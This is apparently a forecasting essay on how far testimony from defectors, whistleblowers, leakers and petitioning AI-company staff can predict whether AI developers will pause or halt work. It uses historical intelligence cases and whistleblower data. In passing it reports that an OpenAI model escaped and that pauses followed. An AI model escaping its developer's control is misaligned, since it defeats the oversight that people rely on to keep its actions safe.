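A 5% share of staff signing is weak evidence of how many agree. It would result if half the staff agreed and a tenth of those signed, or if a tenth agreed and half of those signed. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, thought the text too weak, feared for their careers or never seen it. Anthropic's higher share could mean that its staff worry more, or that they felt safer signing after their chief executive did.

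Selection continued after people signed, since only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes two of these commenters, both from OpenAI, who went further than the petition. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the expected acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. These two are the most quotable of the few who commented, so their views can't be taken as typical of a group of more than 20,000 people.

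### What the petition shows about each employer

Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. This makes the company's endorsement weaker evidence about its plans, since a company that helps with the wording can make sure the result is acceptable to it. It also means the 350 signatures from OpenAI were not a protest against management. Altman did not sign, as The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* notes, though he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to pace its work.

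That interview also hinted at OpenAI's summer pause three weeks before the company described it in writing. But news reports can obscure the exact meaning of even a chief executive's remark. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had paused its testing, while Axios reported that it had paused training its models.

Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed the petition, and the company endorsed it. Google gave only a general statement about developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta's chief scientist signed, but Mark Zuckerberg argued on the same day that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was itself more dangerous, as Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports. The signatures of 62 Meta employees were therefore a poor guide to what Meta would do. thezvi found xAI conspicuously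 missing. Its staff may have disagreed with the petition, been afraid to sign it, or never received it.

The petition is very weak evidence that any of these companies would halt alone, because a company that meant to race until everyone stopped together could endorse every word. Suppose 70% of companies that planned to halt alone would endorse it, and 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so an endorsement would raise a 5% forecast that a company will halt alone to just under 6%.

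Endorsing the petition is better evidence that a company would join a slowdown led by governments. If 90% of companies that would join endorsed it, compared with 45% of those that wouldn't, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 30% forecast would rise to 46%. The 45% allows for companies that endorse it for good publicity or, as critics quoted by Huxiu suspected, to change the rules of a race they are no longer winning.

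The petition may have mattered more to the companies than to outside forecasters. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge, meaning that people know others share their concern and know that the others know it too. A rival's public endorsement could make a company more confident that the rival would also stop if the company stopped first, even if neither plans to stop. The race models depend on that confidence.

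Later events fit this cautious reading. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition and both paused training in 2026, while Google and Meta did neither, as far as outsiders know. But OpenAI had already begun restricting its training when it endorsed the petition, and its September pause followed a new escape. Anthropic had the highest share of signatories, yet in August it played down the need to pause.

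The companies also spoke differently to different audiences. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) gives Altman's position in September as "Pacing is not stopping", so even a promise to pace development is evidence for a slowdown but hardly any for a halt. In its November share filing, Anthropic told investors that its use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). It also warned them that using AI to build AI could be a considerable safety risk. Later that month, it postponed its next flagship model. A forecaster relying only on the July petition would have expected more caution than Anthropic promised investors, while the filing alone would have led them to miss the delay.

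## How reliable have defectors from weapons programs been?

Some of the best-documented inside witnesses are defectors, people who leave a state or its program and give information to an outside government or the public. Inspectors and historians later checked many of their claims about weapons. The table compares four defectors and an exile group.

| Witness | Access | Likely motive | Claim | Support at the time | What proved true |
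|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curveball," Iraq, 1999 | Junior engineer, fired in 1995 | Asylum | Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks | Three weak sources | Nothing about the trucks |
| Hussein Kamel, Iraq, 1995 | Ran the weapons programs | Break with Saddam Hussein | Iraq had destroyed its weapons but kept the plans | Much on past work, little on the destruction | The main claim |
| Vladimir Pasechnik, Soviet Union, 1989 | Headed a research institute | Unease about the work | A large germ weapons program was running despite a treaty | Older suspicions | The main claim |
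| Ken Alibek, Soviet Union, 1992 | Second in command of the program's civilian front | A new life in the US | The same, in more detail | Pasechnik, site visits | The main claim; some later ones remain unproven |
| National Council of Resistance of Iran, 2002 | Unnamed sources | Overthrow of the government | Secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak | Satellite images within months | The sites, but not the stated purpose of Natanz |

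### Curveball

An Iraqi in his late twenties flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. At first he said he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that he changed his story in a refugee center full of other Iraqis and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to make biological weapons. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) notes that CBS later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

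Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001. It passed summaries to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other US agencies. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, the DIA's collectors never tried to check who he was because they thought that was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible.

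The BND would not let Americans question Curveball, saying that he hated them and spoke no English. His answers, mostly in Arabic, were summarized in German and then in English, and CIA artists turned his rough sketches into detailed drawings. In May 2000 the BND let one American doctor, posing as a German, take a blood sample that might show exposure to germ weapons. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English.

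Curveball's claims also grew after they left Germany. His German handlers told the Los Angeles Times that he had described working on equipment at one site, had never seen anyone produce a germ weapon, and knew of the other sites only secondhand. But President Bush spoke of firsthand witnesses to at least seven mobile factories. The handlers also said Curveball had only heard rumors of a fatal accident, while Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that an eyewitness had been at the site when 12 technicians died. According to the commission, Curveball himself claimed to have been there, so it is unclear how much of the exaggeration was his.

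Several people doubted Curveball well before the war. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path the trucks supposedly took. CIA analysts suggested the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 British intelligence wrote that it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's reporting, but that he sometimes behaved like a typical fabricator. According to Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, a BND official told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing things.

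In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, relying mainly on a defector known as Curveball. It called him "credible," apparently meaning that the machinery he described could work. It also cited multiple sources. Besides Curveball there were three, each of whom had supplied one report on mobile facilities. One recanted after the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another a fabricator before the estimate, but it had not withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it.

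The two sides of the CIA's internal argument about Curveball met on 19 December. Drumheller's group chief said that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the supporting evidence proved only that he had been to certain buildings. The lead analyst replied that his information was detailed and accurate, and that she had confirmed much of it on the internet. The group chief answered that Curveball could have found it there too. The analyst prevailed, partly because the official who had called the meeting regarded her as the expert on the case.

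Officials dispute what happened next. Drumheller says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and its director, George Tenet, by telephone on the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin does not remember such a meeting, and Tenet does not remember such a warning. Prados adds that, according to Tenet's memoir, the BND official later denied using the word "fabricator." The commission concluded that the criticism became milder as it rose through the agency and found no evidence that anyone passed it on to Powell.

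Powell spoke on 5 February 2003. Three days later UN inspectors searched the warehouse, found the solid wall where Curveball had described doors, and detected no biological agents. The invasion began in March. Investigators then found Curveball's personnel file, which showed that his employer had fired him in 1995, and travel records showing that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew all his reports in May. He held to his story until 2011, when he told *The Guardian* that he had invented it to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

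Curveball's false claims about Iraq's biological weapons also distorted judgments on subjects he had never discussed. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* said that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on confidence about its biological ones.

### The general who said the weapons were gone

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the industries that made Iraq's banned weapons. He fled to Jordan in August 1995. Two weeks later, officials from UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) questioned him in Amman for about three hours.

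According to UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, he told them, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. But he also said Iraq had kept blueprints, data on microfiche and two missile launchers, and he called the launchers a first step toward returning to production.

He was right about the weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (the CIA-led team that searched for them) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and probably the last of its bulk biological agents in 1991 or 1992. He was less reliable on details. Within a few minutes, he said both that the biological weapons were destroyed after the inspectors visited and that they were destroyed before the inspectors arrived.

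Kamel's testimony that Iraq had halted its weapons programs had little effect, partly because he had also revealed how much Iraq had hidden. His defection led Iraq to admit to more work on the nerve agent VX and to a large biological program, and to hand over a mass of documents. Analysts learned that Iraq had deceived them for four years and that they had underestimated it. They could check these revelations, but inspectors told Kamel they had found no traces of the destruction of the biological weapons. Searches could not completely prove his account of a halt, although finding one hidden bomb would have disproved it.

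The inspectors also kept Kamel's testimony quiet. *Newsweek* revealed it in February 2003 and reported that they had hoped to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* (2003) recounts that a CIA spokesman called the story false, but a complete copy of the interview notes surfaced two days later. Bush had already cited Kamel's defection in an October 2002 speech on the Iraqi threat, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*. Nobody could question Kamel again, because he had returned to Iraq in February 1996 and the regime had him killed within days.

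A CIA review from 2006, published by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed analysts for not looking at Iraq's conduct "through an Iraqi prism". Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret to hide that it had ever had them. It later had trouble proving they were gone, which looked to outsiders much like continued concealment.

### The Soviet germ program and Natanz

Pasechnik and Alibek instead reported that the Soviet Union had continued its biological weapons program after promising to stop under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons. Pasechnik directed a Leningrad institute within Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a far larger effort than Western agencies had suspected, including work on plague that antibiotics could not treat.

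Britain and the United States protested privately, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials still denied everything. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the program had continued in breach of the treaty.

Physical evidence supported the two men on one important point. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Alibek's claims about work he had not run himself are less well supported. Specialists doubted his suggestion that Soviet scientists had combined the smallpox and Ebola viruses, and by then he worked in American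 biodefense, a field that gets more business when people are alarmed about such weapons.

The National Council of Resistance of Iran had a stronger motive to mislead than either of them. It is the political wing of an exile movement that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, and the United States listed it as a terrorist organization at the time. In August 2002 it announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, and described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. That December, analysts at a Washington research institute used satellite images to identify Natanz as a probable uranium enrichment plant, and IAEA officials confirmed this on a visit in February 2003.

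Journalists have reported that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information, but how it knew remains uncertain. The group's later record is worse. In 2015 it announced another secret enrichment site, and independent analysts traced its photograph of the vault door to the website of an Iranian safe maker. Hostile groups have a reason to lie, but they also have a reason to look hard for damaging facts, so observers should check their claims rather than dismiss them.

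### Four ways a witness can be wrong

An error of fact is an honest mistake about something the witness was in a position to know, such as Kamel's confused dates. It usually doesn't undermine the main claim.

A defector's knowledge can go stale. One who escaped five years ago may truthfully describe a program that has since stopped. If 3.3% of programs stop each year, the rate for unfinished nuclear programs, a program that was running when the defector left has an 85% chance of still running five years later.

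A report of a halt also becomes less reliable with time. If a halted program has a 5% chance of restarting each year, a report that was correct when it was made has about a 70% chance (0.95^7) of still being correct seven years later.

Inferences that go beyond what a witness had access to are harder to notice, because the witness may be honest and the rest of the account good. *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) describes an exile, "Source One," whose information on Iraqi military sites held up after the invasion. He had also guessed that some facilities were connected with banned weapons, but told his questioners he was unsure. DIA analysts extrapolated from these guesses, and their conclusions then circulated as if they were his. An interviewer can limit this damage by noting for each claim whether the witness saw it, heard it or inferred it, and when.

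An observer can correct a wrong date, discount an old report or set a guess aside, and keep the rest of a witness's account. But if the witness invented the central claim, even the accurate details lose their value as evidence, because a liar will include whatever true details he can find, as Curveball did when he described real buildings.

Intelligence agencies can also be too suspicious of defectors. In the 1960s some CIA officers believed that the Soviet Union was sending false defectors as part of a master plot. They gave a defector no credit for naming a Soviet agent the CIA already knew about, and doubted him if he named a new one. Their suspicion made it harder to recruit new sources and led officers to distrust information they could have confirmed, according to an internal history released by the CIA (2019). The agency confined one KGB defector, Yuri Nosenko, for more than three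 years before clearing him.

### Why famous cases give no accuracy rate

Four of the five witnesses in the table were right about their main claim, but this doesn't show that defectors are right 80% of the time. People remember these cases because a war followed or a secret program came to light. Suppose that 60 of 100 defectors are mostly right and 40 are mostly wrong. If 5% of the accurate ones and 20% of the inaccurate ones become famous, three famous defectors will be accurate and eight inaccurate. Only 27% of the famous defectors would then be accurate, less than half the real rate. Under other assumptions, the rate among famous defectors could just as easily be too high.

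It is also unclear whether to count witnesses, reports or claims. Curveball was one witness, but he generated almost 100 reports, and Kamel made dozens of claims in a single evening. Many claims are never clearly confirmed or refuted. Those that are tend to concern places that inspectors could later enter, as in Iraq after 2003.

Nobody seems to have published a useful study of this question, one that takes every defector whom one agency questioned over some period and checks a random sample of their claims against archives opened later. The nearest thing is a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) review of defectors supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, the exile organization led by Ahmad Chalabi. Agents had questioned at least half a dozen of them, and several had invented or exaggerated their credentials, according to OODA Loop (2003). The review found that no more than a third of the information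 was potentially useful, and attempts to follow up those leads generally failed. The United States paid more than $1 million for the information, The Independent reported. A former DIA official who helped to question about 50 Iraqi emigrants in Germany told the Los Angeles Times that most of what they said was "garbage."

Both figures come from Iraqis who could gain money, asylum or a change of regime by offering information. They are a reason to expect little from volunteers in that position, but they provide almost no evidence about the reliability of a senior official like Pasechnik, whose job the British could confirm.

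### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence services try to make such judgments systematic with the Admiralty code, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe as widely used in defense and security since the 1940s. The code gives each report a letter for its source's reliability and a number for its content's credibility.

| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
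| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter grade depends on the source's record. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces guidance in which an F means there is no earlier reporting to judge the source by, not that the source is untrustworthy. Most defectors start with an F. The number grades the report separately, so that the system can record a doubtful report from a good source (B4) or a plausible one from a bad source (E2).

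The number can mislead anyone trying to detect a halt, because grades 2 to 5 measure how well a report agrees with what the service already believes, from high consistency to blatant inconsistency, according to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024). In the late 1990s most analysts thought that Iraq was hiding weapons. Curveball's story would therefore have earned a 2 or a 3 and Kamel's claim of complete destruction a 4 or a 5, which would have made the false story look more credible. A forecaster who starts from a prior probability and then gives a report less weight because it is "improbable" also counts the prior twice.

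*Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) found that the two grades US Army officers gave under the code were strongly correlated, although the rules required them to judge each independently. If officers simply match a report's grade to its source's grade, the second grade adds little.

Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*, ran two experiments with 25 and 27 professional analysts. The analysts saw every combination of letter and number grades and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. They agreed fairly well when the two grades matched. The further apart the grades were, the more the analysts disagreed, and the less consistent each was when the same combination came up again. In these small samples, the code gave the least guidance on reports with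 conflicting grades, such as an unlikely claim from a well-placed witness, where users most need it.

### Can an interviewer tell who is lying?

From the autumn of 2002, the CIA pressed the BND for permission to question Curveball. When the CIA finally questioned him, it concluded that his information was unreliable, partly because of his manner. But experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting lies by watching and listening to a speaker. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people tried to spot lies without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. People with professional experience did no better than students.

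Listeners accept 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so an interviewer's belief in a witness has a likelihood ratio of 0.61/0.53, or 1.15. It would raise the probability that the story is true from 50% to just under 54%. A judgment that the witness is lying would lower it from 50% to 45%. Most of the experiments used minor lies with little at stake, and an interviewer who spends weeks with a defector may do better. But an official's remark that he met a defector and found him believable should hardly change a forecast.

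Interviewers detect lies much better when they hold back evidence and let the witness contradict it. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig and colleagues (2006) taught this method to half of 82 police trainees before all 82 questioned people about a staged theft. The trained group correctly judged whether someone was lying 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The CIA officer who finally questioned Curveball did something similar when he confronted Curveball with satellite images that contradicted his account. Analysts had known about that contradiction since 2001.

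### A rough likelihood ratio

A forecaster can combine a source's access, motive and record with any corroboration to estimate how much more likely a report is if its claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are rough judgments made in hindsight, so the fact that they fit two old cases does not prove that they work. The estimate starts at 2, for a stranger with a specific story, and each row multiplies it.

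| | Stronger | No change | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | ×3: confirmed to have held a job where they would see it | ×1: claims to have seen it | ×1/2: heard it from others |
| Motive | ×2: the claim costs the witness something | ×1: mixed or unknown | ×1/2: a false claim would bring the same reward |
| Record | ×2: earlier claims checked out | ×1: none | ×1/2: changed story or earlier errors |
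| Corroboration | ×3: independent evidence of something only an insider would know | ×1: fits what is already public | ×1/3: physical evidence conflicts with it |

A result below 1 should normally count as 1, since a worthless report shouldn't change the forecast. A result above 10 should count as 10, because the four factors overlap and few outsiders know a witness well enough to justify a higher number. When a witness says a program is still running, the likelihood ratio for a halt is 1 divided by the result.

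In January 2003 the CIA knew that Curveball wanted asylum, that a friendly intelligence service had found inconsistencies in his account, and that a wall blocked the route he said the trucks used. Nobody had confirmed that he had held the job he claimed.

2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.17, which counts as 1

His roughly 100 reports should not have changed anyone's belief in the mobile laboratories. A more generous analyst might have ignored the wall and the inconsistencies and treated the other sources as independent confirmation. The result would then be 2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 3 = 3, which would raise a 50% belief to 75%. That is still well below the certainty Tenet expressed when he told senators "we know" in September 2002.

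By the end of 1995, Kamel was known to have run the weapons programs, and Iraq's own documents had confirmed much of what he revealed about the past. His motives for saying the weapons had been destroyed were mixed, because the claim helped a regime he wanted to be rid of but also let him take credit for disarming it. The inspectors had no independent proof of the destruction.

2 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 12, which counts as 10

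An analyst who had given only a 20% chance that the weapons were gone should have raised it to 71%. By late 2002 the defector's information was seven years old. The 5% yearly chance of a restart assumed earlier leaves a 70% chance of no restart over those seven years, so the probability that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and not rebuilt them would have been 71% × 70%, or about 50%.

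## What can company insiders and leaks reveal?

A company insider is easier to vet than a defector like Curveball, because former colleagues or pay records can confirm that she worked there. It is harder to tell whether her job gave her access to what the observer wants to know. For example, an employee can see a model fail a test without knowing how the chief executive will respond.

### What an employee can know

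| Claim | Who would normally know | Value for forecasting a halt |
|---|---|---|
| A model failed a safety test | Testers and their managers | Good if the company has promised to stop after such a result, otherwise weak |
| A team has lost staff or computing power | Most of the team | Fits a slowdown, but the work may have moved elsewhere |
| A training run is late | Engineers on the run | Weak, because shortages and software faults also cause delays |
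| Leaders disagree about the danger | People in the meetings, then their friends | Weak, because leaders also disagree at companies that carry on |
| The company has decided to stop | A few leaders, until they tell the staff | Strong, but seldom available early |
| The company would stop if a rival did | Possibly nobody | Weak, even from the chief executive |

Some halts are impossible to foresee, even for insiders. OpenAI's September pause came after a model escaped that same day, so even Sam Altman could not have known the day before that the company would pause. An insider could have known how closely the company watched its models and what it planned to do if one escaped. That knowledge would have supported a forecast that OpenAI would pause if a model escaped, but not a forecast of when that would happen.

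Staff can also be unaware of events that have already happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it occurred. During that week, an employee could have honestly but mistakenly said that nothing was wrong.

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the inside access from a job at a leading AI company would be as useful as knowing now everything he would know roughly 2.5 months later. He says this is close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

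He considered three kinds of inside knowledge:

- **Safety work.** He ranked this first. Staff know how their company trains models to behave, what goes wrong, and how managers react to bad news.
- **Capabilities.** Staff see new models early, but this is worth less than it was. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, while companies now tend to release models soon after testing them.
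- **Algorithms.** He ranked these last, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind the secret ones.

Employees learn such things mainly about their own company, and even there they don't learn everything. Buck thinks a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from a well-connected outsider's to the chief executive's. He is well connected himself, so someone who relies on the news would gain more than 2.5 months. He also expects insiders' advantage to grow if one company pulls far ahead and no longer needs to release its best models.

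Seeing 2.5 months ahead adds little to a forecast about the next year. Suppose an observer gives a company a 10% chance of pausing within a year, spread evenly over the year. An insider who could see all the news of the next 2.5 months and found no pause would lower that estimate only to 8%.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on corporate whistleblowers comes from fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees were the largest group, with 17% of those cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators for 13% each. Auditors exposed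 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, exposed 7%.

The best-known insider is not always the first source. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing the fraud first. Their method may undercount employees, since some reporters probably got tips from staff they never mentioned.

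Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Weak lawsuits were also less common in health care, so the rewards do not seem to have led to many false accusations.

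Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their role after speaking out. The paper gives two figures, 37% and 45%, for the share who hid their identity.

The study cannot show how often whistleblowers are right, because it left out lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which would usually have removed false accusations. For AI, it suggests watching many kinds of sources, since even the group that exposed the most cases exposed only about one in six. The first public sign of OpenAI's worst known incident came from the victim, Hugging Face, not from anyone at OpenAI.

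### How often complaints prove justified

NAVEX, a company that sells reporting hotlines, publishes the largest collection of figures on internal complaints. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organizations. At the median organization, investigators confirmed 44% of the reports they looked into. They confirmed 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, but only 16% of reports of retaliation.

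One likely reason for the gap is that investigators can inspect a threat directly, but to confirm retaliation they must prove why a manager acted. For the same reason, an insider's account of what leaders intend is probably harder to verify than her account of a failed test. The employers also investigated themselves, so the 16% may partly reflect their reluctance to find against their own managers.

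Whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act are an example of insider claims that an outside body examines. The Justice Department investigates each lawsuit in secret, then either joins it or leaves the whistleblower to continue alone. Mayrell (2021), in *Digging Into FCA Stats*, analyzed the department's records of cases resolved between January 2009 and June 2020. The department joined about a quarter of them. The government recovered money in 90% of the cases the department joined and 10% of those it declined.

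These round figures imply a recovery in about 30% of all cases, or odds of 3 to 7. News that the department has joined raises the odds to 9 to 1, and news that it has declined lowers them to 1 to 9.

likelihood ratio if it joins = 9 / (3/7) = 21

likelihood ratio if it declines = (1/9) / (3/7) = 0.26

Both ratios exaggerate how well the department can tell good claims from bad ones, because its help also makes a case easier to win. The department brings federal investigators and can threaten to bar a company from government contracts. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) found that the department also chose cases for reasons other than merit, including its own resources and the defendant's power.

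Whistleblower suits that the government declines to join can also be strong. They brought in 13% of the money from all whistleblower suits between October 1986 and September 2025, but 43% in the year ending September 2025, according to figures in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. One large judgment can greatly change a single year's share.

The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a regulator or an outside evaluator with access to the company's systems who examined and backed an employee's claim. That backing should count for much more than support from a second anonymous employee, though a ratio of 21 is too high to use here. If nobody with access has examined the claim, the lack of support means little. The 44% can serve as a rough starting point for judging a complaint about present conduct. None of these figures measures how often insiders are right about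 what their leaders will do next.

### Four claims about OpenAI

| Date | Claim | Source | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | People leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize it or risk losing their shares | Former staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo, and company documents | Altman admitted the clause, and OpenAI dropped it within days | Right |
| October 2024 | OpenAI would release a model called Orion by December | Unnamed people, through The Verge | It came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 | Right model, wrong date |
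| March 2026 | OpenAI had halted its erotic chatbot indefinitely | Unnamed people, through the *Financial Times* | OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research | Right |
| September 2026 | OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | *The Wall Street Journal* | OpenAI confirmed it the same day | Right |

Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI forecasts and policy, had refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His claim was easy to check because it concerned a document that other people also had.

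The Orion report described a plan, and Altman dismissed the report as "fake news". A spokesperson said OpenAI had no plans to release a model with that code name that year. This proved literally true, but it would have been wrong to infer that no such model existed. The leaked date may also have accurately reflected a plan that later changed, in which case the source was reliable even though the forecast failed.

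Of the four cases, the chatbot is the closest to the departing employee's story of doubts among leaders. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* summarizes the *Financial Times* report, whose sources said that staff and investors had worried about minors and emotional dependence. The company had already delayed the release while it debated whether to scrap the project. Doubts came before the stop in this case, but the chatbot was a side product, which a company can give up much more easily than its main line of models.

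*The Wall Street Journal* was right about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Ray dates OpenAI's confirmation to the same Monday. According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model had improved in one respect, being less "lazy" about hard tasks. The report was still poor evidence that OpenAI was giving up on such models, because by November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195*.

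Suppose 30% of companies close to a halt would drop a planned release in a given quarter, compared with 15% of other companies. The Journal's report would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise a 5% forecast of a halt to 9.5%.

The three correct claims were about an existing document or a decision already made. Two of them were about stops, and they gave outsiders no warning because OpenAI had already decided. News of projects can arrive much earlier, because a big project occupies many people for months, while a decision to cancel it may involve a few people for a few days. Reporters wrote about a secret OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, ten months before the company released the resulting model, o1.

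Like the famous defectors, these four cases cannot give an accuracy rate, and all of them come from one company.

### What shapes an insider's account

Employees who own shares have a reason to oppose a pause as well as to keep quiet about danger. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause would most hurt the people who make models more capable. They tend to have high status in the company and could take their knowledge to a rival, so leaders who fear losing them have a reason never to pause. The essay suggests that companies run internal betting markets on a pause and warn staff if one is likely within a year. Ordinary employees would then have real knowledge of the company's plans, and their leaks would be much stronger evidence.

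Exit agreements can forbid former staff to reveal secrets (nondisclosure) or to criticize the company, even based on public facts (non-disparagement). OpenAI's old terms did both and also forbade people to mention that the agreement existed, so an outsider could learn nothing from the silence of someone who had left before May 2024. OpenAI then released most former employees from the ban on criticism, but not from their duty to keep secrets. They may now call the company reckless, but could still be sued for revealing a confidential plan to halt a program.

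Criticism from an insider who moves to a rival is hard to interpret. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. A new employer gives a witness a reason to criticize the old one, but Leike may have chosen Anthropic because he already believed the criticism. His claim about computing power was easier to check than his claim about safety. Several people familiar with the team told a reporter that month that it had never received the 20% share of computing power OpenAI had promised.

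Strong beliefs affect what people notice and remember. An employee who expects AI to end in disaster may see a routine delay as proof that the leaders are finally frightened, while a colleague who thinks the risk is overblown may not remember the delay.

People in a personal conflict often give different accounts of the same event. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said he was fired partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security, while the company said his security concerns had not led to his departure. In the fraud study, 29% of the named employees had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether they had lost their jobs for complaining or had complained because they lost their jobs.

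### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job at a leading AI developer is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers may not punish them for reporting or forbid it by contract. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

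Older laws cover other cases. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. When someone's information leads to a large case, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. This could apply if a company misled investors about safety.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 should change a forecast of a halt very little. They cover insiders who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to the press, so the public may hear nothing. They also apply only to reports of danger or lawbreaking, which would not include news that a company has decided to halt.

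Legal protection may not persuade many people to speak either. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 changed how often employees exposed fraud. SB 53, like that law, offers no reward. In the earlier example about resignations, a silent year had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 when the chance of a gag was 50%. If SB 53 cut that chance to 40%, the ratio would rise to just under 1.2. A silent year would then raise a 5% forecast of a halt to 5.8% instead of 5.5%.

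The act's reporting rules may be more useful. Buck notes that developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months. From 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymous totals of the reports from protected employees. A sudden rise in those totals would be worth noticing, although it could also mean more people had heard of the law.

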